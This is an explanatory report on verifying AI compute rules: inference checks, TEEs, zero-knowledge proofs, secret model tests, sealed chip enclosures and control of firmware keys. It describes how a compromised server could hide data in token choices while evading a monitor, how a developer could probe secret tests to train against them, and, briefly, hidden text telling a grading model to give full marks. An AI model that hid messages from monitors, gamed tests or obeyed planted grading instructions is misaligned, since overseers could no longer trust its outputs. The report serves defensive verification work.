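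An operator can hide a message in the text its servers send out. Wherever the check would accept either of two tokens, a compromised server can pick one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. Under the rule that Rinberg and colleagues tested on a 30-billion-parameter model, an attacker could hide at most 0.5 per cent of what unchecked text could carry, or about 0.1 bits per token. They estimate that this would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. Cankaya and colleagues also assume 0.1 bits per token but estimate under three days, because they assume a data centre that sends out far more text.

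Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that the rule was hard to use as an alarm. When they triggered the alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous, it gave a false alarm in at least 98 per cent of honest series of 250 answers and missed a simple attack completely. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately did not specify how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this is only one way to apply their rule.

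The new method adds up evidence across answers and treats a difference as more suspicious when the leading tokens were not close to a tie. It flagged an attacker who didn't know the seed in every simulated series, usually after 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged an honest server. An attacker who knew the seed could change only the near-ties and was much harder to detect. On one 30-billion-parameter model, this attacker hid 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without being detected. At that rate, stealing a model would be slow, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens.

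Removing the rounding differences may be a better solution. Cankaya and colleagues note that many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and number of simultaneous requests are the same. They also cite the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which has published software that gives the same results regardless of the number of requests, reportedly with little loss of speed. If operators used such software and logged their settings, the verifier could demand an almost exact match and largely close this route.

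### Three places to run the check

A check can run either inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the operator's chips or in a separate facility. Alternatively, the operator can compute a mathematical proof that it followed the rule.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is convenient because the records never have to leave the building. *INTCC* (Bing, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a system that checks a developer's commands inside a TEE while the developer works on another party's private data. The system slowed the fine-tuning of language models (further training of a finished model) by less than 5 per cent and data analysis by less than 17 per cent. Bing and colleagues assume that nobody breaks the TEE itself, but a regulator can't assume this of an operator with access to the server's memory.

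Checking jobs in a separate facility avoids relying on the suspect's machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a mutually trusted data centre that re-runs declared jobs and could in principle report only whether each one was correct. It warns of practical security problems, since the records might be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. Cankaya and colleagues propose using gateways like the one above to control everything that enters or leaves the facility, so that its chips need not be trustworthy.

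Nobody seems to have published the running cost of such a facility. The computing it needs depends mainly on how much work it repeats, so re-running 1 per cent of a training run adds roughly 1 per cent. Shavit thinks developers would accept that overhead much more easily than one of 20 per cent.

The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the operator show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The verifier doesn't repeat the computation and needs no trusted hardware. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe three common building blocks:

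- **Commitments** fix the model's weights and the intermediate results.
- **Lookups** handle steps that are awkward to write as simple arithmetic. The operator proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.
- **The sumcheck protocol** handles the multiplications, which consist of very long sums.

In the sumcheck protocol, the operator claims that a sum of 2ⁿ terms has a certain value. In each of *n* rounds, the verifier sends a random number and the operator replies with a short formula that must agree with the previous round. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum with a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. An operator making a false claim has only a tiny chance of passing every round. The operator can instead generate the random numbers with a hash and record the exchange in a file that anyone can check later.

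Producing these proofs takes far longer than the original computation, but the methods are improving quickly, as two systems published in November 2026 show. Anthropic's FlashProve works with a Llama 4 model of 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which process each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models of about 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checking compliance with AI pacing requirements as a possible use of such proofs.

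| System | What it proves | Largest model (parameters) | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a text of 1,024 tokens | 400.7 billion | 59 seconds, or about 9 each in batches |
| Sable | A whole text of 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 93 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One step of light fine-tuning | 13 billion | 2–4 minutes |
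| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on the auditor's inputs | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Checking a proof is quicker. It takes about 19 seconds for Sable, and *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different method, reports about 21 seconds for FlashProve.

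Proving every answer would be too expensive, but proving a random sample would not. At Sable's speed, proofs for 3,200 texts of 4,096 tokens each would keep one GPU busy for about three and a half days. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, they would cost roughly $200.

However, both proof systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the operator has to serve customers this altered version. In Sable, the altered version of a 32-billion-parameter model ranked the same token first as the original did at 86 per cent of positions, though two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests. FlashProve hides the weights but doesn't check the server's random choices among likely tokens, where an attacker could hide a message. Sable checks those choices but isn't zero-knowledge, so it suits open models better than secret ones.

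Proofs of training are much further from practical use. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step it proves. At that rate, the 29-day training run from the first section would need about 79 years of proving on the same chips. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by certifying how well the finished model performs, which takes an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the number of training steps. Because it doesn't verify the steps themselves, it can't show whether the run stayed below 10²⁵ operations.

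| | TEE on the operator's chips | Separate facility | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under 5% for fine-tuning in INTCC | The share of work repeated, plus the building and guards | 41–95 times the cost of inference, about 1,000 times for fine-tuning |
| Model sizes shown | 397 billion parameters for inference, about 43 billion for training | About 32 billion in published tests of re-runs | 400.7 billion for inference, 13 billion for fine-tuning |
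| Operator and customers must trust | The chip maker and the checking program | The facility's isolation and staff | The mathematics and their own software |
| Verifier must trust | The chip maker, and that nobody has tampered with the server | The facility's equipment and staff | The mathematics and the checking software |

None of the three can detect a job that the operator never declared, so each still needs the gateway or a complete list of chips and the jobs they run.

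A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the weakest choice for a regulator that already suspects the operator, despite its low cost. Cryptographic proofs are becoming realistic for spot checks on inference, but re-running samples of the computation in a facility is still the only plausible way to check the training of a large model.

### Secret tests for secret models

Checking a rule about what a model can do requires testing the model. The developer doesn't want to give the auditor its weights. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret because the developer could train the model to pass them. Questions about biological weapons may also be dangerous to share.

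A TEE can in principle keep both secrets, as it can protect the hospital's records and the developer's weights in confidential inference. The program inside runs the auditor's test on the model and releases only a signed score. It also hashes the weights so the auditor can later confirm that the developer's customers are using the tested model.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for public funding agencies. The agency keeps its model and marking scheme secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. The TEE signs a record that links the original application, the version that the model read, the model and marking scheme, and the result. An outside auditor can then confirm that the agency used the declared model without seeing the model itself. Bicakci stresses that this doesn't make the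 evaluation fair or correct. An application can also manipulate the evaluation, for example through hidden text instructing the model to give full marks, so the design cleans each document and records anything suspicious.

Bicakci's system is only a proposal, but INTCC is a working system with two-way secrecy, though for training and data analysis rather than tests. A hospital could supply patient records, and a developer could supply the code to learn from them. The records stay in a protected part of the TEE, while the developer works in a separate part and can see only results that the hospital's policy allows. The system commits to a log of what the developer did, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the auditor that the log obeys the policy. The auditor sees neither the records nor the code. Fine-tuning slowed by under 5 per cent, including on a real language-model workload on AMD's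 SEV-SNP, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to secret tests.

### What a verdict gives away

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information, so a verifier that can ask unlimited questions can learn almost anything. Suppose the developer wants to hide the exact size of a training run below 10²⁵ operations. The verifier asks whether the run took more than 5 × 10²⁴, then halves the remaining range with each new question. After 20 questions, it knows the size to within about 10¹⁹ operations, or a millionth of the original range. The hospital is even more exposed, because a single question could reveal whether a named patient appears in its records with a certain diagnosis.

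Developers can exploit repeated verdicts too. A developer that may retake a secret test without limit could submit versions of its model that each refuse to discuss a different topic. If the score drops, that topic is in the test. After 50 attempts, the developer would have checked 50 topics and could train the model on the ones that lowered the score.

Some cryptographic proofs have a similar built-in limit. Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the numbers inside a closed model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the model's weights. A regulator that demanded 3,200 proofs a month would reach that point in just over six months. FlashProve hides the weights, but each of its commitments can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

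The two sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance and limit how often the verifier may ask them. They could choose the records with the same kind of coin flip the gateway uses, so the verifier can't single out the hospital. The facility could also give one verdict for all 3,200 records instead of one for each. If the operator is honest, everyone expects this verdict to be "within tolerance", so it reveals almost nothing.

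A failed check, however, may lead to the increasingly close investigations described in the first section, so the limit has to allow for the questions investigators would ask.

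## How well can a chip be sealed, and what does the seal cost its users?

Checking jobs in a separate facility requires the operator to keep detailed records, perhaps for a year, and hand some of them over. A trusted processor next to each AI chip could check the work as it happens, so nobody would have to store or move those records. This is the idea behind flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set out an early version in August 2024. Petrie and colleagues, including David Dalrymple, published a broader version in April 2025, based on a concept by Dalrymple.

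### What the guarantee processor sees and sends

The design puts an AI chip, all its memory and a smaller guarantee processor inside one sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read all data and instructions going in or out. It can also read part of the chip's internal state. Petrie and Aarne discuss five kinds of measurement it could use in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

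| Measurement | What it could help to check | What it exposes to the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the chip's memory | The model's structure | Weights and patient records |
| Instructions sent to the chip | The kind of work | The developer's methods |
| Traffic between chips | Which chips work together | Intermediate results |
| Performance counters | The number of operations | The rough structure of the job |
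| Power draw | The kind of job, as a cross-check | Little, if the readings are slow |

A single chip in a large training run mostly multiplies tables of numbers, which reveals little about the run as a whole, so the guarantee processors have to combine their information. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most promising, the developer's software declares each operation, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to check the declarations. They suggest making the guarantee processor fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5 per cent of the total.

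To enforce a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the processors also need a running total for each model, which has to move with the weights from chip to chip. Suppose two groups of chips start from the same partly trained model, which has already taken 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and each group adds 1 × 10²⁴ before they merge their results. The correct total is 6 × 10²⁴, but if the processors added the two groups' totals, they would count the first 4 × 10²⁴ operations twice, get 10²⁵ and stop a legal run.

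The guarantee processor could stop any run that reaches the limit and report nothing, instead of sending the verifier a signed claim that the run stayed within the limit. The verifier would then only need to know that every chip has an intact seal and the right rule, and the hospital would never notice the rule.

### One component that can read everything

This gives the hospital more privacy than a system that stores its requests for later inspection. But every chip has a guarantee processor that can read patient records and model weights unencrypted. A flaw in the shared design could expose every customer at once, and anyone able to change the processor's firmware could use it to spy on customers.

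The operator would have trouble noticing a malicious guarantee processor. The processor encrypts the data that leaves the enclosure, so nobody outside can check whether it has added something. It also generates the keys, and could choose ones that an eavesdropper can guess. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for connecting chips, each device encrypts everything it sends with one key, which it shares with all the recipients. They point out that an attacker who breaks into one device could therefore read what its partners send and forge messages from them.

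One suggestion for making an open design easier to trust is to compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors. Builders could also use reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure makes hidden changes easier to find, or install three processors from different manufacturers and approve runs by majority vote. The vote would prevent one bad processor from approving an illegal run, but it would not keep the data secret, because all three would read it and any one of them might leak it.

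How much a customer gains therefore depends on whom it already trusts. The hospital already relies on Nvidia's closed-source firmware, so an openly audited guarantee processor would add fairly little risk. A state that suspects the manufacturer would be putting another component it suspects next to its most valuable data.

### Meshes, radio waves and keys made from the case

None of this works if the operator can open the enclosure and rewire it. One traditional alarm is a conductive mesh, which is a long conductor that winds through the enclosure's walls. A circuit continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance (how much charge it can hold), and a drill that cuts or shifts the conductor changes the reading. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, unusual voltages and sudden temperature changes.

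Radio sensing can cover a larger space with fewer parts. One antenna inside the case sends a signal to another, and the signal's reflections depend on everything in between. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes a ten-day test in which a robot repeatedly lowered a metal needle, one millimetre thick, through holes in the lid of a running server. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, without any false alarms. With radio parts that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions. All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well, and a plastic needle might be harder to detect.

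In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025) tested a thinner needle in a desktop computer and showed how much an ordinary fan can disrupt detection. They used a narrow band of frequencies because the wide band in the earlier work might interfere with other radio services. They also added a panel of 64 small reflectors, which they could switch to change how the signal bounced around the case.

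| Setting | False alarms | Intrusions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random reflectors, fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random reflectors, fan on | 83% | 7% |
| Random reflectors, fan on, less sensitive alarm | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned reflectors, fan on | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned reflectors, fan on, less sensitive alarm | 0% | 23% |

The tuned panel is a clear improvement, but the zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. In both studies, the researchers set the alarm just above the highest reading they had recorded without an intrusion, so none of those readings could trigger it, but a later one might have. Even a false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent is far too high for an alarm that erases keys. The 2021 equipment took about four readings a second, so a chip would give a false alarm roughly every ten seconds.

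The missed intrusions are also more serious than a one-in-five chance suggests, because some positions in the case were consistently harder to monitor than others. An attacker who practised on an identical machine might find a blind spot and use it on every chip. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also considered an attacker who transmits a signal to cancel out the needle's effect. This is much harder if the reflectors change in a way the attacker can't predict, and at the best frequencies fewer than 10 per cent of such intrusions went undetected. But the settings unaffected by the fan may not be the hardest to predict, and a finished product would need settings that meet both requirements.

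The enclosure can also supply a secret key that unlocks the device's other secrets. Manufacturing always leaves small random differences in the mesh, so no two meshes are exactly alike. When the device starts, a circuit measures these differences and calculates the key from them. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer calculate the key.

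This protection needs no battery, since the key doesn't exist while the power is off. But Petrie and Aarne note that the calculation might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe a workaround in which the circuit, once it has produced the key, monitors the mesh and deletes the key if anything changes.

### What the alarm should do

Erasing the keys protects customers' data and stops the device from signing any more claims, but the AI chip may still work. To prevent illegal use of the chip, the alarm has to disable it too. It could burn out essential circuits with excessive voltage, or permanently flip thousands of tiny one-time switches in the chip. The switches have to be built into the chip from the start, whereas makers could add the voltage circuit to existing designs. A less destructive option is to encrypt the firmware with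 the enclosure's key. This is weak against a well-funded attacker, because many chips run the same firmware and one leaked copy could get all of them working again.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Sencan, 2025), presented at a security conference that August, describes the more drastic method of destroying the chip with a small explosive charge. About half of the eight trials destroyed the chip, and success depended on where the charge sat. Permits, transport and safe handling remained unresolved, and a data centre seems unlikely to accept thousands of such devices.

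Petrie and colleagues would keep the alarm completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a hacker or a hostile government that took over the guarantee processors could destroy a whole country's AI chips at once.

### From 23 watts to 1,200

Banks and other organisations already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices called hardware security modules. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, the US standard known as FIPS 140-3, defines four security levels for them. atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) lists the physical requirements.

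| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case or coating, with an alarm on covers and doors |
| 4 | An alarm around the whole device, and protection against extreme conditions and induced faults |

According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a level 3 device must erase its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* describes a module, designed for level 4 of the previous version of the standard, that destroys its secrets and permanently stops working. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with a level 4 certificate in April 2025. They knew of no public break of these, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. They thought a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though the cost per device was hard to estimate.

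An operator that wants to hide a two-month run has to open 5,000 chips. If opening each chip cost $1,000, the total would be $5 million, which a large developer could easily afford. At $1 million each, the total would be $5 billion, and almost any other way of getting computing power would be cheaper.

The certified modules also use far less power than AI chips. A level 3 module from Thales (2024) draws at most 18 watts. The IBM 4769, which has a level 4 rating in NIST's *Certificate #4553*, draws at most about 23 watts, according to IBM. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts, about 50 times as much as the IBM module draws. A small module can sit inside a solid block of protective material, but an AI chip would overheat. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the existing research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and they expect adapting it to take substantial work.

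Designers could put the seal between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. They could also seal the cooler in with the chip and let the heat out through the wall of the enclosure. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a probe, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, the coolant inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. The liquid design seems easier to defend because no opening leads to the chip.

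### Repair, price and delay

Repairs weaken a seal, because a technician who can open it to replace a broken chip can also open it for other reasons. With one chip per enclosure, the operator can throw the broken unit away. A larger enclosure is easier to design but harder to maintain. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 will have about ten failed chips after three years. The operator could install ten spares at the start, but this would add 14 per cent to the number of chips. Spares suit Nvidia's 72-chip racks better than the grids Google uses for its own AI chips, because one failure in a grid disrupts the routes between the other chips.

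Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations required it and 20 per cent with strong political support. By that measure, the spares alone would make a sealed rack too expensive for regulators to require without strong political support.

The seal could also surround a whole room. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting model weights, calls for shielded racks in secure facilities with controlled entrances. Technicians can then replace chips freely, but the seal relies on the operator's own guards. The standard also calls for the chips themselves to protect models from physical attack.

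The guarantee processor may also slow the work down. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs and 128 with the rest of the server and the network. A processor that checked all the traffic between the chip and its memory would have to be extremely fast. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour building it into the network card, which handles the least data and which other companies can replace. Ansari found no published estimate of how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

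A network card can't monitor what happens between GPUs in the same machine unless it can also read their memory. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from reading that memory, so Nvidia would have to change that mode before the hospital could have both protections on one chip.

### Three false alarms a day

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 sealed chips and each gives one false alarm per century. That is 1,000 alarms a year, or

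100,000 / (100 × 365) ≈ 2.7 a day.

If every alarm disables a chip, the developer loses 1 per cent of its chips each year. Over three years, the loss exceeds the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne think developers would normally tolerate. If the alarm only erases keys, the developer can keep the chip, but somebody has to inspect it and give it new keys before anyone can trust it again.

The work in progress is easier to protect. With three alarms a day, a developer that saves its model once an hour would lose half an hour of work per alarm on average, or about 6 per cent of each day if all the chips worked on one run. Saving every ten minutes would reduce the loss to about 1 per cent, plus restart time. Developers already have to save often. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster of this size would stop 47 times a day, so three more interruptions would make little difference.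 An alarm rate of one per chip per year would add 274 interruptions a day, almost six times as many as the failures cause.

At the lower rate, false alarms pose little risk to the hospital. The chance that one of its dozen chips gives a false alarm during a four-hour job is about one in 18,000, and the hospital would only have to rerun the job from its own copy of the records. The risk is greater for data that only one sealed device can decrypt. Petrie and colleagues suggest locking a model's weights to particular sealed devices. A developer that did this would need to include several devices, because otherwise a single false alarm could destroy the model.

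Putting more chips in each enclosure reduces the number of interruptions but not the number of chips lost. If each enclosure gives one false alarm per century and holds 72 chips, the developer has about 14 alarms a year instead of 1,000, but each alarm disables a whole rack.

Frequent false alarms also help operators cheat. An operator that opened five chips in a year could hide those five alarms among 1,000 false ones, unless inspectors examined every alarm.

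The published radio tests don't show whether a seal could reach a rate as low as one false alarm per century. The longest test followed one server for ten days, which is too short to rule out even one false alarm a month. The server also stayed in one place, whereas a chip in transit is exposed to vibration, shocks and much larger temperature changes, any of which could alter the readings.

### When a broken seal is enough

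A tamper-evident enclosure avoids most of these drawbacks. It needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and a false alarm leads to an inspection instead of the loss of the chip. Petrie and Aarne point to the seals and cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material, and note that data centres usually have cameras already. Attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but large-scale tampering is much harder to hide, as discussed in the first section.

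This can be enough for a treaty whose members fear what inspectors would report, but the inspections have to be frequent. In the first section's example, 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. If inspectors come every three months, a state could break the seals after one visit and finish the model long before the next. The other members would find out only after the state had the forbidden model. Monthly visits would leave barely enough time to do this, and cameras or regular signals from the enclosures could alert the other members sooner.

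Deriving a device's signing key from its enclosure is a useful compromise. If the enclosure's mesh is damaged, the device can't sign its next report, so the verifier learns of the problem without a visit. The chip may still work, but the owner can no longer pass it off as compliant.

A smuggler beyond the reach of inspectors doesn't care about signing reports, so only an automatic response can stop them from removing the guarantee processor and using the chip freely. The response has to work while the chip is unplugged, so the sensors need a battery. If nothing happens when the battery runs out, the smuggler can wait and then open the case without triggering the response, but if an empty battery disables the chip, a lawful owner could lose a warehouse full of spares.

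Petrie and Aarne similarly note that tamper evidence can support a claim about what a chip has done, but a promise about what it will do needs a response to tampering, since the owner could otherwise break the seal openly and carry on. A state that might leave a treaty is in the same position as the smuggler, so its rivals may want alarms that disable the chips even if inspections work well today.

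### Three ways to build a meter

Ansari compares three designs for counting a chip's operations. One seals a guarantee processor in with the chip, another adapts the performance counters GPUs already have, and the third uses the thousands of small licence-checking circuits described earlier.

| | Adapted counters | Distributed blocks | Sealed guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Weakest, because firmware can reach the counters | An attacker has to defeat many blocks, but no single seal surrounds them | Easiest to seal, but a single point of failure |
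| What the meter itself can see | Detailed activity, but no data | How much of its allowance the chip has used | Potentially all data and instructions |
| What it needs to report | A total | Requests for new licences | A verdict, or nothing |
| Readiness | The counters exist, but secure firmware doesn't | Requires a new chip design | Requires research on both the processor and the enclosure |

Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and sealed processors for international agreements. This seems right in terms of strength, but adapted counters are a good choice for the hospital only if the firmware can keep counting in confidential mode without letting other software read the results.

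The distributed blocks reveal the least, but they can't distinguish the hospital's work from the developer's. The sealed processor can do so without reporting anything, but customers have to accept a component that can read all their data. A regulator that only wants to stop smuggled chips from working doesn't need customers to accept this.

### How long would it take?

Several parts of a sealed chip exist separately. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power, and the radio studies showed that sensing can work inside a computer. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that a company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. According to the advertisement, they prevent even nanometre-sized changes to AI chips, but this is a recruiter's description, not a test result.

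| Date of estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (CNAS, cited by Ansari) | Developing mechanisms on the chip | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to become widespread |
| April 2025 (Petrie and Aarne) | A tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | 1–3 years |
| April 2025 (Petrie and Aarne) | A flexHEG added to existing hardware, if this proves straightforward | 2–4 years |
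| April 2025 (Petrie and Aarne) | Building flexHEGs into new chips and waiting for these to replace older ones in leading AI development | 3.7–7.9 years |

These estimates assume that someone starts and funds the work immediately. Petrie and Aarne describe a project costing $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The enclosure accounts for only 2 to 10 of those person-years, because they budgeted for tamper evidence alone. An enclosure that could disable the chip and withstand attacks by a state would be a separate project. They thought governments with access to classified research might be better placed to assess it.

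They wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Even if work had started in April 2025, their estimate for adding the hardware to existing chips would put the first deployments between 2027 and 2029. O'Gara and colleagues warn that every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without such a mechanism, so they especially value methods that work on existing chips. Petrie and Aarne caution, however, that an attacker may find it easier to separate an added guarantee processor from the chip it monitors.

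## Who should hold the keys and control updates?

A sealed enclosure can protect a chip from physical tampering, but not from whoever holds the key that signs its firmware. Secure boot accepts any firmware with a valid signature, so the key holder can change what the chip does without opening the enclosure. At present, the key holder is normally the chip's designer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible abuse of this signing authority among the problems of relying on hardware from an untrusted designer.

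A single signed update could break the promises to both the regulator and the customers. It could make the licence check accept anything, so the developer could train an illegal model. It could also make a guarantee processor, which reads the hospital's records unencrypted, send copies to somebody else. The hospital's attestation check would probably not reveal this, because it compares the firmware's hash with reference values from the same company that signed the update.

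Forbidding updates would not solve the problem, because nobody could then repair flaws. A flaw in the meter would give every owner of that chip a permanent way around the rule, and a flaw in the guarantee processor would expose customers for as long as the chip was in use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect firmware to need patches even to keep enforcing the rules that everyone has already agreed on.

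### How the Clipper chip failed

The US government announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 to give telephone users strong encryption while letting the police listen in with legal authority. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the system worked and how it failed. Blaze was a researcher at AT&T, the only company that built a full product around it.

Each chip had its own secret key. Two agencies each held one share of it, and both shares were needed to reconstruct the key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit field for the police. It contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the call's 80-bit encryption key (itself encrypted with the chip's secret key) and a 16-bit checksum. Investigators who had recorded the call could send the serial number to both agencies, combine the two shares to get the chip's key, and use it to decrypt the call's key. The chip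 at the other end would not decrypt the call until it had received a valid field, so users could not use the encryption without also giving the police a means of recovering the call's key.

However, the receiving chip couldn't check the serial number or the encrypted key, because it didn't have the sending chip's secret. It could check only the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values, so a user could find by trial and error a field that the receiving chip would accept but that was useless to the police. This let the user keep the strong encryption and escape the restriction without stealing a key or opening the tamper-resistant chip. A 64-bit checksum would have raised the number of possibilities to 18 billion billion. Splitting the keys between two agencies was a sensible precaution against a dishonest official, but it didn't address this mistake.

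The government had classified the design's details, so outsiders couldn't look for errors before the chips went on sale. Blaze found this error by experimenting on a related device that the NSA had supplied, and the New York Times reported it on its front page in 1994.

Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a better checksum. Critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the government had said it could break, and why anyone should trust a secret cipher from the NSA. The growing database of keys would have been a tempting target for spies. Software encryption was also becoming almost free, while AT&T's telephone device with the chip cost over $1,000. The government had given up on the scheme by the end of the decade.

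The economic part of this history may not repeat, since free software can't replace an AI chip, but the objections to secret designs and stores of keys also apply to AI chips.

### Nvidia lifts its own mining limit

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect signs of Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. The card went on sale on 25 February.

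Less than three weeks later, Nvidia released a test version of the driver that lacked part of the limit. Nvidia told TechRadar that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and that the company had withdrawn it (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). By then the driver had spread too widely to recall. Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and that miners could use it indefinitely because it had no expiry date. The driver did only partial damage because some other checks still worked and it was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

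A second signer who measured the mining speed before approving the driver would probably have caught the mistake. An expiry date would have limited the damage.

A year later, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and threatened to publish stolen files unless the company removed its mining limits. According to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*, the leak included two certificates that Nvidia used to sign drivers and other programs. Both had expired, but ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reports that attackers still used them to get malware past Windows. Neither report mentions the keys for GPU firmware, but the theft shows that people who want a restriction lifted may attack its maker, and that an expiry date is useful only if the device checking the signature enforces it.

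Another reason not to leave the maker in sole control of updates is that it could use a safety mechanism to protect its prices. Nvidia announced the mining limit together with a separate line of processors for miners. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip companies could use hardware mechanisms to keep cheaper gaming chips out of data centres.

### The dispute over the H20

In the summer of 2025, Nvidia and the Chinese government had a dispute over who controls the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese data centres to comply with US export controls. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, claimed that the chip had a backdoor and demanded documentation of it, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The regulator also summoned the company, MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again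 after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

Nvidia's chief security officer, Reber, answered both the accusation and the American politicians who wanted such controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber wrote that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Reber cites Clipper as a warning and argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure that an attacker could exploit. The post also rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function, because that is optional software the user controls.

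A narrow, documented mechanism is arguably not a backdoor. Reber objects to controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent", but a buyer could read a licence check's published design before deciding to buy. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that their verification mechanism would not allow arbitrary surveillance, because the chip's user would always know what was being proved and could refuse.

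This answers the charge of secrecy well, but not that of fragility, because a published off-switch still depends on somebody's key. The government had also announced that Clipper had a backdoor.

Even if Nvidia's denial is true, it can't settle the matter for a Chinese buyer. The firmware is closed, so the buyer can't check it, and Nvidia could sign an update next year that adds what it now denies is there.

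Since then, both Nvidia and Congress have moved towards more control. Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip, but it will no longer be the optional feature Reber described once Nvidia makes it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. The licensing bill that Congressman Foster plans for 2027 would go further than the chip-tracking requirements in the December 2026 defence bill. It would make chips stop working without a licence, which is close to what Reber rejected.

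### Requiring several signatures

The most direct remedy is to require more than one signature for each update. The chip would store the public keys of several approvers and install an update only if enough of them had signed it. For an international agreement, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the approvers should be major states or groups of states, all of which should have to sign. For a domestic rule, the approvers could be the chip maker, the regulator and an organisation that represents customers.

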